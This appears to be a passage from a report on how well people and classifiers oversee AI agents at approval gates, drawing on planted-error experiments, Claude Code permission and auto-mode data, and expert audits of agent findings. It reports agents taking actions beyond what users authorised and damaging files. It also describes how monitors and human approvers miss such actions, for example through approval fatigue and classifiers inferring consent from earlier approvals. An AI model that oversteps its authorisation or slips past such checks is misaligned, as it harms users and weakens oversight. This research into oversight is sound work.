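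Feng and colleagues found it harder to search for earlier solutions than to check the mathematics. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five, and none of the drop came from mathematical errors. On three other problems, the agent produced correct solutions that people later found in the literature. The team searched the agent's logs for signs of copying and found none, but the model may have absorbed the arguments during training. Even a complete log can't rule that out, because it begins after training.

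A search can find an earlier solution but can't prove that none exists. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of another AI proof, reports that a volunteer with a strong record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found nothing. It acknowledges that one may still exist. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives some idea of how often such searches succeed. It lists 57 Erdős problems with AI results that involved little human help and have no known precedent. It also lists 24 problems with AI results that involved equally little human help, but for which someone later found comparable work.

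Even before AI systems were involved, mathematicians had trouble knowing whether a problem had already been solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) notes that they have wasted considerable effort on Erdős problems that others had already solved, partly because Erdős scattered his problems across so many publications. An approver can do little more than record where someone searched for earlier solutions and when.

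### Correcting an agent from its output alone

What approvers can't see also limits what they can teach the agent when they reject a result. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) studied an agent that wrote programs for Blender, a 3D graphics package, to build a scene with a house, two or three trees, and one or two cars. A human evaluator looked at the rendered picture but not the code, and judged whether all the objects were present, stood on the ground, did not overlap and had plausible sizes. The agent received this feedback, and functions that worked went into a library for the next cycle of runs.

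Three groups of runs had increasingly detailed instructions. The first had general goals, the second also had numerical ranges, and the third had both plus named algorithms. Each group had two cycles of five runs. None of the 30 runs met all four criteria, and every one failed on collisions between objects.

Three consecutive runs with the most detailed instructions show how the agent got stuck. The agent had to check each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, and it included the ground. Every possible position then counted as a collision, and the program ran out of time before placing the trees or cars. The evaluator reported the missing objects. The agent rewrote the code and the objects appeared, but it had left the house out of the collision checks, so some of them overlapped. When the evaluator pointed this out, the agent put everything back into the checks, including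 the ground, and the program ran out of time again. Both comments described the picture accurately, but neither mentioned the ground.

Wang and Wang then added one instruction, telling the agent to leave the ground out of the collision checks. In three new tests, each starting with an empty library, the agent succeeded within three cycles. The added instruction did not change what the evaluator could see, although Ding and colleagues describe it as adding visibility into the code. The experiment shows that the agent could use a correct diagnosis, but whether a person with access to the code would have found that diagnosis remains untested.

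The comparison has other weaknesses. The successful tests could run for three cycles, while the earlier groups stopped after two. The most detailed instructions also made the mistake more likely, because "everything in the scene" includes the ground, although the other two groups failed without that wording. The study used one evaluator, one task and one family of models.

*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) found much the same pattern in a separate experiment on repairing code. Generic feedback led an agent to rewrite a lot of code without improving it. Reporting only the errors raised its score by 0.12 on average, but the confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.39, so the true gain may be zero. On one task, the researchers also tried feedback that named the root cause, and it worked in all five runs. If the biologist's only objection is that the survival curves look implausible,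 the agent may simply produce different curves.

### How likely an approved claim is to be true

Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's claims is true. The reviewer wrongly rejects a share *f* of the true claims and correctly rejects a share *d* of the false ones, so *d* is the detection rate. Out of all the claims, a share *p*(1 − *f*) is true and approved, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) is false and approved. Dividing the true approvals by all approvals gives

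P(true | approved) = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

If *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, a detection rate of *d* = 0.15 gives 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.17), or 82%. Since 80% of the claims were true before review, approval has added only about two percentage points. Raising *d* to 0.70 gives 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.06), or 93%. All these inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves, not measurements of any agent or reviewer.

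Approval carries no information when *d* equals *f*. A reviewer who rejects 30% of claims at random may seem strict, but the approved claims are no more likely to be true than the rest. The reliability of the agent matters a great deal as well, as the formula shows when *f* stays at 0.05:

| Share of claims that are true | *d* = 0.15 | *d* = 0.70 | *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 93% | 99% |
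| 50% | 53% | 76% | 95% |
| 30% | 32% | 58% | 89% |

With these numbers, if an agent is right half the time, a claim that a fairly careful reviewer approves has a 76% chance of being right. That is lower than the 82% chance for a claim that a careless reviewer approves from an agent that is right 80% of the time.

The detection rate is an average over errors that the reviewer could have noticed and errors that the display hides. In the earlier example, the agent is right 80% of the time. If half of its false claims depend on something hidden, such as a discarded analysis, a reviewer who catches 70% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones detects 35% of errors overall, and an approved claim has an 85% chance of being true. Catching every visible error would raise this only to 88%. A second reviewer with the same display couldn't exceed 88%, however careful, but one who reran the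 analysis on new patients might.

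## Experiments on how well people catch errors at a gate

To measure how often approvers catch errors, experimenters have to know which proposals are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a large test of this kind using its programming agent, Claude Code, which can ask for permission before it runs a command.

### One dangerous command per session

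Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and gave them a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

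The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6%, give or take about two percentage points for chance. Anthropic also ran the commands through its "auto mode" classifier, software that blocks commands it classifies as too risky to run, and it blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that it allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, a detection rate about half a percentage point higher than the classifier's alone.

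The testers also got worse as they went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The software developer Simon Willison thinks this kind of fatigue is real. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, though he points out that the classifier still missed 11%. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who had already been through 50 prompts may have been people who approved things quickly from the start.

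The experiment is good evidence that people approve commands without reading them, but weaker evidence about how they behave on their own projects, because none of the testers' own work was at risk. Someone whose files were at risk might read more carefully, or might rush to finish.

The comparison with the classifier needs more caution. Anthropic published it to explain why the classifier would become the default on most of its plans a week later, so it had a commercial interest in the result. That casts little doubt on the count of 143, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% depends on the choice of commands, and a classifier built to block destructive actions should do well on obviously destructive ones. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because software that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

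The biggest difference from the case of the biologist with the survival finding is that the danger was in the text of the prompt. A tester who read the line and understood it had all the evidence needed to reject it, so the 13.6% is probably closer to a measure of how many people read the prompt than of how many could judge it. The biologist could read every word of the agent's paragraph and still not know that the two hospitals used different equipment.

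### Errors that take an understanding of the rules

The task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, comes closer to judging a claim. Crowdworkers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure above it attributed to an AI system, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves and modeled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

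Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of slips such as confusing two digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as the previous year's. But when a figure came from the right place and broke one of the rules for what counted as a valid value, they caught it only 31% of the time, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss, although the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. With so few tables, each percentage may partly reflect the particular table used, but the pattern fits the gene-family error in DiscoveryAgent's genomics study, which also came from a wrong rule.

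The researchers also varied the effort needed to correct a figure. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through. The Safety Report mentions this result, but the effect was small, and the second group also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for the participants' characteristics. Still, many approval gates have the same imbalance in effort, since approving takes one click and a useful rejection requires an explanation.

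A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't clearly improve accuracy. It also made no clear difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, so three early mistakes weren't enough to make people more wary.

Attitudes to AI and automation mattered more. At least a week before the test, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about them. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors. Those with a less favourable view rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy. The test also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven figures were wrong. Rejecting everything would have scored 57%, and approving everything 43%. With an agent that is right 80% of the time, those scores would be 20% and 80%,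 and a habit of doubt might well cause more wrong decisions than it prevented.

### Believing in a system before seeing it work

A favourable view of AI can influence people even when they have no evidence about the system they are dealing with. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied this in 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Each participant could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted both. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking the second alone. Taking only the second makes sense to someone who treats the choice as evidence of what the AI predicted.

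In the first study, 41% of participants took only the second box when they were told that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger second study, the figures were about 43% and 15%. Nobody told participants how accurate the AI was, but they estimated its accuracy at about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. There was no real prediction, so they can't have been responding to the system's quality.

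In a further study, participants played the game for five rounds and saw the outcome of each. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share who took only the second box fell, but it was still 30.6% in the last round. Naito and Shirado conclude that the effect survives repeated failure, because the share was 15.3% under random selection in the second study. This comparison is less secure than the others because it is between two separate experiments.

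These results don't measure how well people catch errors, since the participants had no output to check, and Naito and Shirado don't regard the choice as irrational in itself. But they suggest that an approver may start with some unearned confidence in an agent. People with higher AI literacy were more likely to give up the guaranteed dollar. The effect also occurred with human predictions. In written scenarios, people gave up the sure reward in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction and in 36.6% when a human expert had, compared with 10.6% when there was no prediction.

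### Physicians and planted errors

Several experimenters have planted errors in medical advice for physicians to find. Unlike most crowdworkers, physicians know a great deal about the subject they are checking.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-generated draft replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Ninety per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

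According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty replies unedited. They missed the errors in about 67%, so in roughly a quarter of cases they must have edited the reply and left the error in place. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the editor found the error. If the biologist tidies the wording of the agent's paragraph, she has read it, but her edit log will look much like one from a real check.

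Training people to evaluate AI output doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

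Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval about 8 to 20). Only half of the recommendations in the altered set were faulty, so the loss on those cases could be about twice as large. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registered protocol, specifies that the people scoring the answers would not know which group each physician was in. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians still did worse when some of the advice was wrong, but it can't show whether the course helped.

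An older experiment with mammograms best shows how experience affects people's ability to catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of each gap may exist because right suggestions helped the radiologists, not only because wrong ones misled them.

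It isn't clear how much of this has to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. A confident postdoc might mislead a biologist just as easily, although a postdoc produces fewer findings than an AI agent does.

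| Experiment | Reviewers | What was wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | They rejected 13.6% |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowdworkers | Four of the seven scored figures | They caught 82% of slips and 31% of rule errors |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Four of 18 draft replies | They corrected about a third |
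| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 trained physicians | Three of six recommendations, for half the physicians | Their scores were 14 points lower with the errors |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions | They rated 20–46% of those mammograms correctly, depending on experience |

### Whether experts do better in their own work

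Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, dispute how far results like these apply to real work. They tried to explain why some studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations find automation bias and others don't, and noticed that the findings varied with who took part and what they were doing.

Five of the studies that found the bias used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, on questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training but gave them a task that wasn't part of their job. Three used experts on realistic tasks, and these found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the literature comes from participants who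 had no reason to make an effort.

This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The survey reports that nine studies found the bias, then sorts ten such studies into groups. It also cites one study in its introduction as finding little or no bias, but later counts it among those that found the bias. Even if the sorting is right, only seven studies tested experts on realistic tasks. Those experts differed from the crowdworkers in knowledge as well as motivation, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

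*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without an AI system. The system improved their accuracy overall, and they adopted a wrong answer from it in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. That percentage is of all the observations made with the AI, including those where it was right, so it may be low simply because the system was rarely wrong. If the system was wrong in 2% of observations, the pathologists adopted a tenth of its errors, but if it was wrong in 0.4%, they adopted half.

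*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers tested whether an algorithm could distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. So the physicians probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. But the comparison included no planted errors, and physicians who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

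The planted-error experiments with physicians refute only part of Ziadeh and Knoche's claim. They show that expert knowledge isn't sufficient, since even the most experienced radiologists, doing the familiar task of reading mammograms, got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. But no patient's treatment depended on those ratings or on the answers to the six written cases in Pakistan. If motivation is what protects people from such mistakes, such experiments will tend to understate how well experts do in their jobs. A scientist reviewing findings for her own paper has both expert knowledge and a strong reason to care, and there is very little evidence about reviewers like her.

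### Turning down correct output

Reviewers also reject correct output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made their own identification and then saw a recommendation, which sometimes contradicted it. The public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, but the cadets were no more willing than the public to take correct advice. Both groups refused correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The size of this imbalance depends partly on how often the system was right, because only correct advice can be wrongly refused.

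Physicians may lose more by under-using a model than by trusting it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without one had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could consult it gained little of that advantage. They may have disbelieved it, asked it the wrong questions, or hardly consulted it, and the scores don't show which.

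Later trials are more encouraging. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than those without it, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis whether the physician saw the AI's opinion first or second. Physicians working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either trial.

People may refuse good advice because they overrate their own skill or because they distrust the machine, and the cadets' refusals and the physicians' scores don't establish which. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites work by Lee and Moray from 1992 in which people leaned towards an automated system when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, which suggests that overconfident people would override it too often. On distrust, Beck and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who saw an algorithm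 make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it did better than humans overall. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* mentions another study in which people penalised machines more heavily than human experts for the same error rate.

At a result gate, rejecting true findings does a different kind of harm from accepting false ones. If 80 of an agent's 100 findings are true and a reviewer catches 70% of the false ones, raising the share of true findings wrongly rejected from 5% to 30% lowers the share of approved findings that are true only from 93% to 90%. But the reviewer then rejects 24 true findings instead of four. Nobody is likely to notice, because rejected findings don't go into the paper, where someone else might test them.

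### What carries over to a scientist

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they planted false findings among an agent's results and had working scientists decide which to accept. Any estimate of how well scientists do at a result gate has to come from experiments where people checked commands, emissions tables or medical cases. Some differences between those tasks and checking scientific results could make the estimate too high, and others could make it too low.

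The split between slips and rule errors is probably the most useful result. A wrong digit in the biologist's table is a slip, which people usually catch. Pooling two hospitals, or defining survival badly, is closer to the rule errors that most crowdworkers missed. The biologist knows far more about tumours than the crowdworkers knew about emissions, so she should catch more than 31% of the errors she can see. If an agent is right 80% of the time and a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of its true findings, an approved finding has a 95% chance of being true when the reviewer catches 82% of the false ones, and an 85% chance when the reviewer catches 31%.

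The approver may also lack the knowledge to recognise an error. Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish expertise in a subject from expertise in data analysis. A geneticist who knows a gene well can still fail to recognise an unsuitable survival model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Agents make it easy for scientists to work just outside their specialism, where they are non-specialists and answers are harder for them to verify.

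The decline over a long session may matter less for findings, because a scientist might review three in a week, while a programmer sees 50 prompts in an afternoon. But if the agent also asks permission for each download and file change, the request to approve a finding may come after dozens of other approvals and may look the same on the screen.

A scientist also has hopes for the result. The biologist may have suspected this gene for years, whereas no tester in Anthropic's study wanted the dangerous command to run. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own mistaken one, it reinforced the mistake, an effect the researchers called *false confirmation*. Time pressure weakened this effect. Caring about the outcome could therefore make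 a scientist check a surprising finding more carefully and a welcome one less. An experiment that used only findings nobody cared about would not detect this.

A direct test would give scientists a mix of true findings and findings altered to be false, all from their own fields, with the agent's full trace available. The experimenters would count how many of each kind the scientists rejected and record how far into the trace they looked. It is hard to make the findings matter to the scientists, because someone given a false result in a real project could put it in a paper before learning it is false.

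## Records of how people use approval prompts

Usage records come from people working on their own projects, so the results matter to them. The records show what people approved, but because nobody planted errors in the projects, they usually don't show how much of it people should have rejected. Most of the available figures are about programming, and many come from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from spring 2026, reports that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Neither account explains how the company counted, so the rise is hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or newer users may behave differently from long-time ones. Users do, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

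### Why people reject plans more often

Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people examine plans closely but approve commands with little scrutiny. Repetition could explain this, since a developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day and presumably far fewer plans. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 34% said they had become less careful about requests over time. Asked how they handle requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. Carelessness may be more common than these figures suggest, since people seldom exaggerate their own.

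About 77% of the respondents also said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do when a request is unexpected. A high approval rate could therefore come from people who skim harmless requests and read dangerous ones, although most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. Wang and colleagues found that products give the most information with plans and file changes and the least with single commands, which usually appear as one raw line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and attributes the damage in 31 of them partly to a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. In one case, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine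 but executes whatever the script contains, so even a careful user could not see the danger from the prompt.

Some rejections have nothing to do with errors. A user may turn down a workable plan because they prefer a different approach. Once the user accepts a plan, most of the commands that follow just carry it out, and the user has already had a chance to object.

Finally, a plan contains many decisions, so it has more chances to include a bad one. Suppose that a user objects to 3% of an agent's individual decisions, and that a plan contains 16 independent decisions. The chance that the user objects to at least one is

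1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%

A person paying the same attention to both would then reject 3% of commands and 39% of plans. The figure of 16 is an assumption chosen to match the data, and real decisions are rarely independent, but the example shows that the gap could arise without a difference in care. Separating these explanations would require grading a random sample of commands and plans, including the ones users approved.

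### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 30 are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970. A second reviewer rejects 30 proposals at random without reading any. Each bad proposal then has a 3% chance of being rejected, so this reviewer catches an average of 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 bad proposals.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad proposals caught | Good proposals rejected |
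|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 97% | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| Random | 97% | About 1 of 30 | About 29 |

The random reviewer also has about a 40% chance of catching none. Someone who saw only the click log couldn't tell the two apart.

Software can also infer too much from past approvals. Anthropic tested its auto mode classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

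### Switching the prompts off

Many people turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

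These choices should lower the approval rate. If users write rules for the commands they always approve, the remaining prompts should be the more doubtful ones, and the people who would have approved everything may have stopped seeing prompts. The rate is still 97%, so users may be approving most of the doubtful commands too, or there may be few doubtful commands.

People who switch off approval prompts may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in.

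The survey by Salerno and colleagues fits this account, since 69% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works. But people also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

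Anthropic also warns that programming is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test the output before they release it. The change may be slower, or take another form, where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it, as with the biologist's survival finding.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm in manually and automatically approved sessions. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A rating of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. According to Anthropic, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained unrequested harm rated 7 or higher, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. The rate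 was higher with manual approval at every level of severity the company tested.

This comparison concerns real work and real damage, unlike the experiment with paid testers. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the monitoring may flag manual and automatic sessions at different rates. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the monitoring flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged or how many there were in total.

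Users also chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Someone in the manual group with a rule that allows any Python command may never have seen a prompt for the harmful action, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it excluded such cases. If it didn't, some of the 6.3% is harm that nobody approved. A model judged the harm, and another model decided what to block in auto mode. If both models miss the same kinds of harm, the automatic sessions will look safer than they are.

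An experiment with no link to Anthropic found no comparable advantage for automatic review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group answered an approval prompt for each action, another relied on a model to review the actions, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

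The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. Compared with that group, people who approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, and the model's review blocked 14.5 points more. The roughly 6-point advantage of people over the model could be due to chance. The people approving each action saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, so they had less reason to tire than a programmer in a long session.

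The rules failed mainly because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide case by case. When asked, they usually approved actions they had never requested, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

### Trusting an unchecked literature summary

Records of scientists at approval gates are much scarcer. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied CoSLR, a system that helps with systematic literature reviews, which use a documented method to search for and compare the studies on a question. CoSLR drafts research questions and search terms, summarises papers and writes a report. It has three checkpoints, where the researcher must approve the search, choose the papers and validate the report.

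In autumn 2025, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the system for about 15 minutes each, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two people (35%) answered 4 or 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues interpret the high ratings as willingness to accept unchecked output. Of the 40 people who identified as researchers, 12 answered 4 or 5, compared with 10 of the other 23, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

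A third is a worrying share after 15 minutes, but it measures an attitude, and nobody recorded whether participants opened the papers behind a summary. People may still check a summary they trust before putting their name to it, or click through one they distrust, since a single confirmation is enough to pass each checkpoint. People who expected CoSLR to save more time also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.30). Because no participant had completed a full review, Islam and colleagues suspect that both answers partly reflect a general attitude to AI.

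### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a better record of what people do, over a much longer period. It covers the work of 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The researchers counted pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to shared code, and a colleague usually reviews the changes before they are added. It is similar to a result gate because the reviewer sees finished work.

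Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
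| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment, like a plain yes, can follow a careful reading, but people with twice the load are unlikely to read everything as closely as before.

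The developers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. This points to a shortage of reviewers' time more than to misplaced trust in AI. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so its own policy caused part of the decline.

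*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for much of it.

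The loss of human review had no obvious effect on the company's code. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet. Developers often discover faulty code when a program crashes or a customer complains, whereas a false claim about a gene could remain in the literature for years before anyone tried to reproduce it.

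## Expert checks of results that agents produced

Experts can estimate how often an agent's findings are wrong by redoing the work behind a sample of them. The company Edison Scientific arranged a check like this for Kosmos, a system it released in November 2025. Kosmos's developers had earlier worked on Robin. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and searching the literature. An average run executes about 42,000 lines of code and reads about 1,500 papers. The scientist can't intervene during a run, so all the reviewing happens at one very large result gate at the end.

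### The accuracy of 102 statements

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They sorted the statements by whether each came from a data analysis, the literature or an interpretation that combined the two. Experts then marked each statement supported, refuted or unsure. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite answer. The experts found 79.4% of the statements accurate.

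| Origin of the statement | What the expert did | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis with their own code | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts are inferred from them. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Edison's own researchers also chose the three reports.

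The figure for interpretations is also generous, because the experts had to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct. They therefore counted a sensible inference from a wrong number as supported. If 57.9% of the inferences are reasonable, 85.5% of the analyses behind them are right, and the two kinds of error are independent, then only about half of the interpretations (0.579 × 0.855) are reasonable and also rest on a correct analysis.

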